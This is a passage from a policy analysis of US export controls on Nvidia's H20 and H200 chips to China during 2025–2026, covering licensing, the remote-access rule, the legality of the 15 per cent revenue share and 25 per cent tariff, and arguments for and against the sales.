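BIS also limited the new policy to chips sent from the United States to users inside China and Macau. Shipments from other countries stayed under the presumption of denial, as did sales to Chinese companies' foreign data centres. Chips made in Asia therefore had to travel through the United States, where laboratories could test them and the government could collect its 25 per cent as a tariff. The policy also gave a Chinese company a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

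### Approvals, deliveries and Nvidia's halt

The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers in the first half of 2026, including Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But on 14 July Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few" shipments had taken place and called the quantity "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

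Sales rose soon afterwards. Financial Express (2026), drawing partly on Reuters, reported that Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products for Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. This includes the H200, but Nvidia did not report its sales separately. The $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, and about half of H20 revenue in the quarter when the 2025 ban began.

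On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She left them out of the sales forecast. Nvidia has not explained the decision or said whether it is permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive that month. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported that he returned after Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring him back.

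One likely reason for the halt is that chips were piling up at the border. Reuters, as relayed by Financial Express, reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, where Beijing restricts imports. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had probably already been shipped under US licences. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

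The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Revenue of $2.4 billion from that many chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Most of the chips therefore cannot have been in that quarter's sales, and Kessler's testimony suggests that few were in Hong Kong before mid-July. Either most arrived after 25 October, or Nvidia had delivered them without yet recording the revenue, or the 600,000 figure is too high. The $2.4 billion comes from Nvidia's own results and is the safer measure of what it sold.

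### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. Since 2023 BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it had not said whether this covered foreign data centres that rented computing power to Chinese customers. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres multiplied in South-East Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

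On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences to obtain the chips. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), some exporters had been unsure because a year earlier the administration had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, President Biden's plan for licensing AI chips worldwide. The guidance dealt with Chinese companies that owned chips abroad, but left open whether they could rent chips owned by others.

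On 16 November, the day before Nvidia announced its halt, BIS issued an interim rule on remote access to GPUs, which took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS counts linked data centres together to stop operators from splitting capacity between sites. Knowledge includes being aware that such use is very likely, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking.

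The threshold is low by the standards of AI developers. It equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Only 200 B300s would reach it. The 10,000 H200s that some Chinese internet companies reportedly received directly have a combined TPP of about 158 million, or 13 times the threshold. Washington had therefore licensed much more computing power for individual companies inside China than a foreign data centre could now rent to Chinese customers without a licence. One possible justification is that a foreign data centre may have Blackwell chips, which the H200 licences exclude.

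The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. A data centre in Malaysia that bought chips for local customers would need permission to later rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS gave operators already providing that much computing power 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. A supplier also needs a licence if a data centre uses the chips to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

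BIS introduced licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk that buyers would pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the weights of AI models.

Lawyers have questioned BIS's claim that the 2023 wording had already prohibited renting chips to Chinese companies. The National Law Review commentary mocked it as a ban that nobody had noticed, and WilmerHale pointed out that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS also said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government. Treasury Secretary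 Bessent leads the trade talks with China, so the rule was not simply the work of officials outside the negotiations.

China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the understandings between the two presidents, though neither published account of the Busan meeting contains a promise not to impose new chip controls.

### The truce at the end of 2026

Bessent announced on 24 September that the truce would last until 10 January 2027, two months beyond its original end. Washington had first considered three to six months and Beijing had wanted longer, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. American officials complained that China was $17 billion behind on its agreed farm purchases and slow to deliver rare earths. MOFCOM said it would seek a further extension in high-level talks before the end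 of the year, according to Global Times' *China, US extend Kuala Lumpur trade arrangement to Jan 10* (2026).

The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule was meant to continue for the same two months, but BIS had not yet published the necessary notice when Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) described the extension. Without that notice, the rule would have returned automatically on 10 November. The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026) reported that Beijing had formally extended its suspension of 24 percentage points of tariffs and of its special port fees for American ships.

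The remote-access rule was the first serious test of the extended truce. China had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for Biden's chip controls, and had suspended the ban after Busan. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, and Beijing could have retaliated by letting it expire. On 24 November, eight days after BIS released the new rule, China extended the suspension to 10 January, according to The Straits Times. A researcher at the Commerce Ministry said Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China still had "many options".

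Tariffs could still disrupt the truce. The Supreme Court overturned Trump's emergency tariffs earlier in 2026, and the administration planned to replace them with duties under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. Greer expected to finish an investigation of excess manufacturing capacity by the end of the year, and it could lead to such duties. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the total would not exceed the rates agreed with China, and Beijing said it might adjust its own measures in response. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, a few weeks before the truce expired.

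## The government's 15 and 25 per cent shares

Trump presented both chip decisions as earning money for the United States. For the H20, his administration asked Nvidia and AMD for 15 per cent of their revenue from China. For the H200, it charges a 25 per cent tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. The tariff has a published legal basis, but the 15 per cent share never seems to have had one.

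### The 15 per cent arrangement

On 10 August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their Chinese revenue from Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in exchange for export licences. Trump confirmed this at a press conference the next day, saying that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Jensen Huang had bargained him down. Bessent soon talked of extending the idea to other industries, asking, "Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?" (quoted in Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*).

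The share probably played no part in the talks with Beijing. Officials had promised the licences in July, weeks before anyone mentioned a payment. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that the share was an add-on meant to raise revenue.

The administration announced the arrangement before settling how it would work. On 12 August Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said the Commerce Department was still working out the mechanics and the legality. The government had still issued no regulation at the end of the month, so Nvidia had no official definition of the revenue to count, no due date and no procedure for paying. The company warned investors that a demand for a share of revenue could expose it to litigation, according to investingLive's *Nvidia (NVDA) call now*.

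No regulation appears to have followed. In a quarterly filing in August 2026, Nvidia (2026) again recounted the history of the H20 licences but did not mention the 15 per cent share. It said it had been "unable to sell our H20 inventory" because Beijing had restricted the sales.

The government collected little or nothing from Nvidia. According to a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Even if all those chips went to China under a licence, the government's 15 per cent share would have been about $7.5 million. AMD may have owed more. It reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025, which would make the government's share about $58.5 million, but it is unclear whether AMD paid.

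### The legal objections to the 15 per cent

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars BIS from charging any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The ban is not limited to fixed application charges, so a percentage of later sales could also count as a fee. The payment's connection to the licence applications is hard to deny, because Trump himself described the payment as his price for approving the sales.

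The second objection is constitutional, so Congress could not remove it by changing the act. Under Article I, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The southern states, whose economies depended on exporting crops such as tobacco and rice, wanted this protection because northern states might control Congress. The Supreme Court has applied the clause strictly in four cases relevant to the 15 per cent share.

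- In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876) the Court upheld a charge of 25 cents for a stamp on each package of tobacco meant for export. The stamp showed that the package was exempt from the domestic tobacco tax, and the price did not depend on the package's value. The Court treated it as payment for a service that prevented fraud.
- In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901) it struck down a stamp tax on export bills of lading, the documents a carrier issues for a cargo. Congress had taxed the paper and not the goods, but the Court held that the effect was the same.
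- In *United States v. IBM* (1996) the government argued that the clause should permit a general tax that did not single out exports. The Court refused to make that exception and struck down a tax on insurance premiums as it applied to goods on their way abroad.
- In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) exporters challenged a harbour charge of 0.125 per cent of a cargo's value. The government called it a fee for the use of ports. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much its owner uses a harbour.

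*U.S. Shoe* is the closest case to the chip arrangement. Like the harbour charge, the 15 per cent share rises with the value of the goods, and its rate is 120 times the harbour rate. BIS does no more work on a licence when Nvidia charges a higher price, so the government would struggle to describe the share as payment for a service.

The administration has not published a full legal defence. Its officials described the share as something the companies had agreed to, and a government lawyer could build two arguments on that description. The first is that the share is not a tax, because taxes are compulsory and Nvidia could have avoided paying by not selling to China. The second is that the act bans charges on applications, whereas this payment would be due only after a sale.

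The appeal to consent is weak. Nobody has a right to export a controlled chip, but the Supreme Court does not generally let officials use a discretionary permit to obtain what the Constitution forbids them to demand directly. It applied this principle to money in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), in which a Florida agency asked a landowner to pay for work on public land in return for a building permit. That case concerned property rights, so a court considering export taxes would use it as guidance but would not be bound by it. The timing argument is better, since the act refers to applications, but it would not resolve the constitutional objection.

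The courts may never test these arguments over the H20. A plaintiff normally has to show a concrete injury, and the companies that would have paid need the government's export licences, so Nvidia had more to lose by suing than by paying 15 per cent.

### How the H200 tariff works

For the H200, the administration used a tariff instead. On 14 January 2026 Trump signed a proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), that put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips. The tariff took effect on 15 January, the same day as the BIS rule that opened the way to H200 licences. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* (2026) names the H200 and AMD's MI325X among the chips covered.

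Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds to threaten national security. The charge reaches chips bound for China because of where they have to travel:

1. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings the chips into the United States, because its export licences require an inspection there.
3. Nvidia pays the 25 per cent tariff on bringing them in.
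4. After the inspection, Nvidia ships the chips to the Chinese customer.

The tariff exempts most other imports, including chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) therefore describes it as a tariff on chips "not intended for use in the United States". Importers can usually reclaim nearly all the duty on goods they later export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

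Unlike the 15 per cent share, this charge has almost certainly raised money. Nvidia said in August 2026 that any H200s shipped under the licences were subject to the tariff, and that it had been unable to pass any of the cost on to customers. The shipments then made up less than 1 per cent of its quarterly data-centre revenue. The $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales came in the following quarter.

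The tariff also shifts risk onto Nvidia, which owes it when the chips enter the United States and cannot reclaim it if Beijing then blocks the delivery. Under a revenue share, Nvidia owes nothing unless a customer buys the chips. Nvidia had already taken a $0.4 billion charge for H200 inventory and purchase commitments in the first half of its 2027 financial year.

### Is the tariff on firmer ground?

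The tariff has a much stronger legal basis. The Constitution bars taxes on exports but expressly allows Congress to tax imports, and Congress has delegated some of that power to the president through Section 232. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court held that this section let President Gerald Ford charge fees for licences to import oil. The Court's 2026 decision against Trump's emergency tariffs concerned a different law. The customs service collects the money, so BIS can say that it charges nothing for the licence.

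The doubts come from how the licence and the tariff work together. BIS's licences require Nvidia to bring the chips to the United States, where the proclamation taxes them on import but exempts most chips that stay in the country. *Fairbank* suggests that the Court might judge the tariff by its effect rather than its label, and treat it as a charge on chips leaving the country. The tariff is not refunded when the chips are re-exported, which strengthens this reading, although the first Trump administration also refused such refunds on its steel and aluminium tariffs. The government could reply that a Taiwanese chip that stops in America for testing is not an article "exported from any State" as the framers meant the phrase, and none of the cases above settles the question.

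The tariff also fits poorly with the purpose stated in the proclamation, which is to encourage American production and reduce reliance on imported chips. An H200 sent on to Shanghai after inspection does not make any American data centre more reliant on Taiwan, and the chips that do increase that reliance are exempt. The Federal Register text never mentions China or exports. Judges have usually given presidents wide latitude to decide what threatens national security, so this mismatch may not matter much in court.

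The tariff applies to goods entered "for consumption", a customs term for goods formally entering the American market. Companies can normally bring foreign goods into a foreign-trade zone, which customs treats as outside the country for duty purposes, test them there and send them abroad without paying duty. Nvidia nonetheless describes the tariff as a result of the inspection requirement. If its licences prevent it from using such a zone, the tariff begins to look like the licence fee that the 2018 act forbids.

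### What $1 billion of sales would yield

The 15 per cent applies to revenue and the 25 per cent to import value, so the two are not directly comparable. Import value is normally the price the importer pays the foreign seller. If Nvidia imports the chips from its manufacturers in Taiwan, that price could be far below what the Chinese customer pays Nvidia, because the difference includes most of Nvidia's profit. Customs does not publish what an importer declares, so the table uses several possible import values for chips that Nvidia sells to Chinese customers for $1 billion.

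| Charge | Amount it applies to | Government receives | Share of the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent of revenue | $1 billion | $150 million | 15 per cent |
| 25 per cent tariff, import value equal to the sale price | $1 billion | $250 million | 25 per cent |
| 25 per cent tariff, import value 60 per cent of the sale price | $600 million | $150 million | 15 per cent |
| 25 per cent tariff, import value 25 per cent of the sale price | $250 million | $62.5 million | 6.25 per cent |

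The last row is based on Nvidia's average costs, which were a quarter of its revenue in the three months to July 2026. The H200's costs may be higher or lower. If the declared value is below 60 per cent of the sale price, the 25 per cent tariff brings in less than the 15 per cent share would have. The tariff on the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales would be $600 million if Nvidia declared the full sale price, but the true figure may be much smaller.

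### What the charge changes for policy

A charge on sales gives the government a financial reason to approve them. Gordon reported that John Moolenaar raised this objection in August 2025, warning against a precedent that "incentivizes the government to grant licenses". Since 2026, refusing an H200 licence has meant lost tariff revenue for the Treasury as well as a lost sale for Nvidia.

The amounts are too small for this to be a strong incentive at the Treasury. Even $600 million is about a hundredth of 1 per cent of the federal government's yearly revenue. Trump also suggested in August 2025 that he might let Nvidia sell a cut-down Blackwell chip, then refused, although a share of those sales would probably have brought in far more. The incentive may be stronger for a president who wants to show voters that he got something for the chips than for officials who manage the budget.

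The charge does not make the sales safer. A Chinese military laboratory that obtained an H200 would get the same computing power from it whether or not Nvidia had paid the tariff. The rate rose from 15 to 25 per cent as the chips became more powerful, which makes sense as pricing but does not reduce the security risk. The inspection is a real check, but BIS could require it without a tariff.

If Nvidia absorbs the tariff, the Chinese buyer pays the same price and has no reason to order fewer chips, so the tariff doesn't reduce harm as a tobacco tax does, by making people buy less. It could still discourage Nvidia from selling, but probably not by much. Even if the tariff took 25 per cent of the sale price, Nvidia would keep half the price as gross profit on a chip that earned its average gross margin of 75 per cent.

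The money could help if the government spent it on enforcement, for example on more BIS officers to check how Chinese buyers use the chips. The proclamation does not set the tariff receipts aside for this, and the administration never announced such a plan for the 15 per cent.

China also gives up nothing when Washington collects the tariff. As long as Nvidia cannot raise its prices, the money passes from an American company to the American government, and a higher rate would hurt China only if Nvidia stopped selling.

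## The case for selling

Supporters of the sales make two different arguments. Bessent and Lutnick treated the H20 as leverage, an older chip that the United States could give up with little loss in exchange for magnets its factories urgently needed. Jensen Huang, David Sacks and Jeffrey Kessler argue that selling helps the United States whatever China gives in return, because it keeps Chinese developers on American technology and takes customers from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Officials sometimes made both arguments in one interview, although the two lead to different policies.

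### The chip as a cheap concession

The case for trading the H20 is that American carmakers needed magnets within weeks, whereas the chip would help Chinese developers more gradually, and American developers would still have much better chips. In July Bessent argued that refusing to sell a chip that Huawei could match would only cost Nvidia sales and push customers towards Chinese suppliers, and in August he said that Washington could negotiate over the H20 because the chip raised no national security issue (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

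Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, rejected the claim of equivalence in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July, writing that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei could then make (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Each man was right about a different measure. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the H200 about 32 per cent ahead of Huawei's best chip, the 910C, in processing power and 50 per cent ahead in memory bandwidth, which gives the 910C a TPP of about 12,000 and a bandwidth of about 3.2 terabytes per second. The H20 has a fifth of the 910C's processing power and a quarter more bandwidth, so it is much worse for training models and probably better for running them.

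Bessent's comparison also left out quantity. The Commerce Department expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. This shortage explains why Beijing might value the H20 even if Huawei had a chip as good. It also makes the concession larger, because an H20 sold to a company that cannot get enough Huawei chips adds to China's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip.

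A defender of the trade can reply that keeping American factories open was worth some extra Chinese computing power, and that Washington kept the licence requirement and could stop approving sales. This is a reasonable defence of the H20 decision if China did supply the magnets in return for the chips. It doesn't apply to the H200, because Trump named nothing China would do in return.

### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

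The market-share argument depends on how hard it is to switch chips. Developers write software for particular hardware, and most use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving to Huawei's chips means adapting that code and finding the faults that appear on the new hardware, so a company that already uses Nvidia's chips has a strong reason to buy more of them. Moolenaar cited a report that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei chips after the Chinese authorities insisted that it try. Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* reported that Lutnick told CNBC he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (the chips and the software that runs on them).

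Huang argues that Nvidia's absence from China would help Huawei. In his statement to Congress on 1 December 2026, published by CBS News as *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, he said that restrictions can give Huawei "a protected home market" in which to grow and develop rival standards. He compared this to 5G, the mobile-network technology of which Huawei became a leading global supplier. Bessent raised the same worry in July 2025, when he spoke of a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Huang also estimates that half the world's AI researchers are in China, and told an audience in October 2025 that it was a mistake not to have them build on American technology, according to Fortune (2025).

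Sacks describes himself as a "China hawk" and presents the sales as a way to win the AI race, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). When BIS changed its policy on the H200, Kessler said that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Huang cites Nvidia's lost business as evidence that the controls backfired. In May 2025 he called them "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 to 50 per cent since the start of the Biden administration, according to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). By October he put it at zero. Huang has a financial interest in these sales, but the decline is real. Its causes are less clear. By October Washington had granted some H20 licences and Beijing was discouraging purchases,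 so the American controls cannot be the only cause.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes the main objection. He wrote in January 2026 that China was "determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another", and that American chips would only help it in the meantime (quoted in The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips, so Amodei has an interest too. But Sacks conceded much of the point. On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump approved H200 sales to China, he said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips." He said the administration had hoped to take market share from Huawei by selling older chips, and that the Chinese government had "figured that out", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Huang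 had said before the approval that he didn't know whether China would accept the H200.

If Beijing can shut Nvidia out, Huawei would stay protected at home even without the American controls. Beijing can also subsidize its chip industry. Bloomberg reported that China was considering up to $70 billion in incentives, equal to seven years of H200 sales at the $10 billion a year that Bloomberg Intelligence thought possible.

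Supporters of selling still have a good reply, because Chinese companies wanted the chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite reports that these companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026. If Washington bans a chip, Chinese companies have to use Huawei's, regardless of what Beijing wants. If Washington allows it, Beijing has to keep its own companies from buying a better product, which slows them down and may lead them to press for exceptions. Sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026 suggest that Beijing did let some chips in, but Nvidia stopped shipping soon afterwards, so the strategy has had little time to work.

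Nvidia's sales may also not take anything from Huawei. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Chinese companies that buy H200s usually do so in addition to Huawei's chips. The sales might even free some of Huawei's output for export, the opposite of what Bessent wanted. Huang's supporters can answer that large orders from guaranteed customers help Huawei pay for new factories and increase its output. That is true over several years, but Chinese data centres can use the chips Nvidia sells in the meantime right away.

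### What dependence would be good for

If the sales work, Chinese developers will keep using American chips. Louis-Vincent Gave, who heads the financial firm Gavekal, compared the plan to a drug dealer's, in which Nvidia hooks China and "then once they're hooked up, we have power over them". ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* raised the question of whether the United States could use that addiction later. The obvious way is to threaten to cut off supplies. But Huang complains that earlier cuts gave Chinese chipmakers energy and government support. If he is right, carrying out the threat would end the dependence within a few years, so the threat would be useful only in a crisis.

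Huang told Congress that setting the global standard can give Washington more control over who gets the most advanced technology, and that foreign users of American chips create openings for American AI models. The first benefit is plausible in countries that can choose freely between suppliers, but weaker in China, where the government decides which chips companies may import. Rhodium Group likewise thought that keeping China dependent on American technology did not fit with Beijing's drive to end that dependence.

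Sales to China also bring in money that Nvidia can spend on designing new chips. This argument was stronger before the controls, when China supplied a much larger share of Nvidia's revenue. Sales in the quarter to October 2026 came close to the yearly pace that Bloomberg Intelligence had estimated, but they were so small a part of Nvidia's revenue that losing them would not force cuts in research. Revenue from the whole Chinese market, which Huang put at $50 billion a year, would matter more, but Nvidia could hardly win most of it with the H200 alone.

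Huang and Kessler both say that sales need security limits. Huang told Congress that national security "must set the boundaries", and Kessler's case depends on the conditions attached to the licences. There are signs that those conditions are loose. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including thousands for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing. The committee also said, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, that the Commerce Department had shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance and relayed their comments to officials. Regulators often ask companies whether a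 rule is workable, and nobody has shown that Commerce adopted the Chinese companies' suggestions. More seriously, Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close military ties had bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist.

### Should a helpful sale have a price?

Bessent made both the leverage argument and the market-share argument in an interview on 15 July 2025, although the two conflict. Under the market-share argument, refusing to sell mainly hurts the United States, so Washington has no reason to wait for Chinese concessions. The leverage argument depends on the sale being a real sacrifice, in which case Washington should demand concessions in return and should not want to sell as many chips as China will take.

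The two positions can be partly reconciled. Governments often ask for something in return for lowering their own tariffs, even when the lower tariffs would benefit their own consumers. A chip sale can also benefit both sides, with China getting computing power now and the United States hoping for influence later. But a negotiator can get something in return for a concession only while the other side believes he might withhold it. Lutnick weakened that belief by saying on television that Washington wanted the Chinese to keep buying. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Financial Times report, his word "addicted" angered senior Chinese leaders and strengthened the push away from foreign chips. The remark may have lost the administration both bargaining power and customers.

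The December decision on the H200 is easier to explain by market share alone. Bloomberg reported that officials had judged Huawei's systems comparable to Nvidia's, citing the CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of Huawei chips to make up for each chip's lower performance. On this view, American developers were giving up little, and Nvidia was entering a market that Huawei would otherwise have to itself. The comparison again leaves out how many chips Huawei can make, since a system that needs more chips uses up its limited output faster.

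Yet the administration's terms did not fit a drive for market share either. The 25 per cent tariff makes each sale less profitable for the company meant to beat Huawei. The administration also kept Blackwell off the Chinese market, although Chinese developers are more likely to choose a US chip over Huawei's if it is a better one. Sacks answered that the United States should sell "not the best but lagging chips". Selling weaker chips limits the risk from each one but does not limit how many China can buy.

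### Selling up to a cap

Phillips-Robins and Tan, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, take the administration's decision to sell as given and propose a limit on China's total compute to preserve the American lead. They define a country's total compute as its stock of AI chips, weighted by each chip's effectiveness, and put the American total at roughly ten times China's. The Biden administration, in which Phillips-Robins advised Raimondo on export controls, had aimed for as large a lead as possible, whereas this proposal accepts a fixed one.

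Moolenaar had made a similar proposal in a letter of 25 August 2025, also published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He had opposed H20 sales a month earlier but agreed that selling some chips could prolong China's reliance on American hardware. Each plan combines a limit on chip quality with a limit on the total.

| Policy | Quality of each chip | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| BIS rule of January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Up to half of US shipments of the same product |
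| Phillips-Robins and Tan | Equal to China's latest widely available chip | Enough to leave US compute at about eight or nine times China's |
| Moolenaar | At most slightly better than the best chip China makes at commercial scale | Enough to leave China's compute at no more than 10 per cent of the US total |

The proposed quality limit is tied to Chinese technology, so the chips sold to China would improve only as fast as Huawei's. The administration reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best American ones, so they would improve as fast as Nvidia's. The H200 would exceed the proposed limit because it is well ahead of Huawei's 910C. The H20 has much less processing power than the limit allows, but it might still exceed the limit because it has more memory bandwidth than the 910C.

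The quantity limit caps China's total compute at a fixed fraction of the American total. Suppose that the United States has 1,000 units of compute and China has 100. Over the next year the American total grows to 1,500, and Chinese factories add 30 units. At a ratio of nine to one, China may have 167 units, so BIS can license chips worth 37. At Moolenaar's ratio of ten to one, China may have 150, so BIS can license 20. If smugglers bring in more chips or Huawei raises its output, BIS can license that much less. The BIS rule does not adjust this way, because its limit is based on American purchases of one product, not on how much compute China already has. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that it could allow as many as 2 million sales.

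Moolenaar would apply the same quality limit to remote access. American cloud companies could rent chips to Chinese customers if they verified customers' identities, logged each computing job, and excluded military users and anyone attempting to train a frontier model. The ban on frontier training comes close to a safety condition because it restricts what customers may do with AI, though Moolenaar's purpose was to hold back Chinese AI.

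The practical weakness of a cap is that nobody knows China's total. The administration estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. If Chinese factories in the example had really added 120 units, China would already be over the limit, but BIS would still issue licences for 37 more, and the American lead would fall below six to one. Moolenaar wanted the intelligence agencies to estimate the total once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial intelligence, and that with only one estimate a year, a mistake would affect a full year of orders for chips that last several years. They would add industry sources and set a stricter ratio if Washington is more worried about selling too much than too little.

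A cap would also make the supply of American chips less reliable. Chinese companies would know that licences could stop whenever American estimates of China's compute rose. A developer planning two years ahead would then have good reason to prepare its software for Huawei's chips as well, which Huang and Sacks want to prevent. Phillips-Robins and Tan claim only that their approach may keep some Chinese developers on American chips.

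## The case for keeping chips out of trade talks

Opponents of the chip sales think the United States should decide on security grounds alone which chips China can buy, whatever Beijing offers on magnets, soybeans or tariffs. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations ahead of Trump's 2026 summit with Xi in Beijing, Chris McGuire argues that Washington should also keep chips out of talks on AI safety.

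### What China cannot make enough of

The opponents base their case on China's shortage of advanced chips. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, calls it "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI". *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) quotes him and reports that Alibaba's top AI scientist saw at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the shortage. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Estimates of Chinese output vary widely, but if the shortage is anything like this severe, chips are worth more to Chinese developers than their price suggests, and a negotiator who values them at that price will ask for too little in return.

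Pottinger was one of 20 people who wrote to Lutnick on 28 July 2025, asking him to restore the H20 ban. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published, identifies only about half of the signatories as former officials, although press reports described the group that way. Most of the others worked at think tanks and advocacy groups, and one was an investor. The signatories pointed out that Chinese developers had ordered H20s in bulk after DeepSeek's success, and that Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had reportedly placed orders worth $16 billion. They argued that the H20's strength at inference mattered more than before because the newest models perform better by doing more computing while they answer.

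They also expected the Chinese armed forces to use the chips and the models that ran on them, and cited the State Department's view that DeepSeek had willingly helped Chinese military and intelligence operations. Finally, they argued that every H20 used up components and factory capacity that could have gone into Blackwell chips for American customers. This argument was weak for the first shipments, because Nvidia already had unsold H20s in stock, but stronger for any new production.

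### What the seller cannot take back

Most concessions in the trade war were easy to reverse. Either government could raise its tariffs again, and China could slow its magnet licences at any time. Washington could refuse new chip licences, but it could not retrieve chips already in China. If the truce collapsed after a year, American factories would lose their supply of magnets while Chinese developers kept a year's worth of chips.

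American carmakers would also keep the magnets they had received. But a chip can train and run new models for years, while a magnet goes into one car.

Once the chips are in China, Washington also has trouble checking who uses them. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found "significant verification challenges" in the January 2026 certifications because buyers can redirect the chips and the most likely buyers have links to the military, Khawam reports. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November show that by May Commerce had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of military-linked companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by then.

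### A control that is for sale

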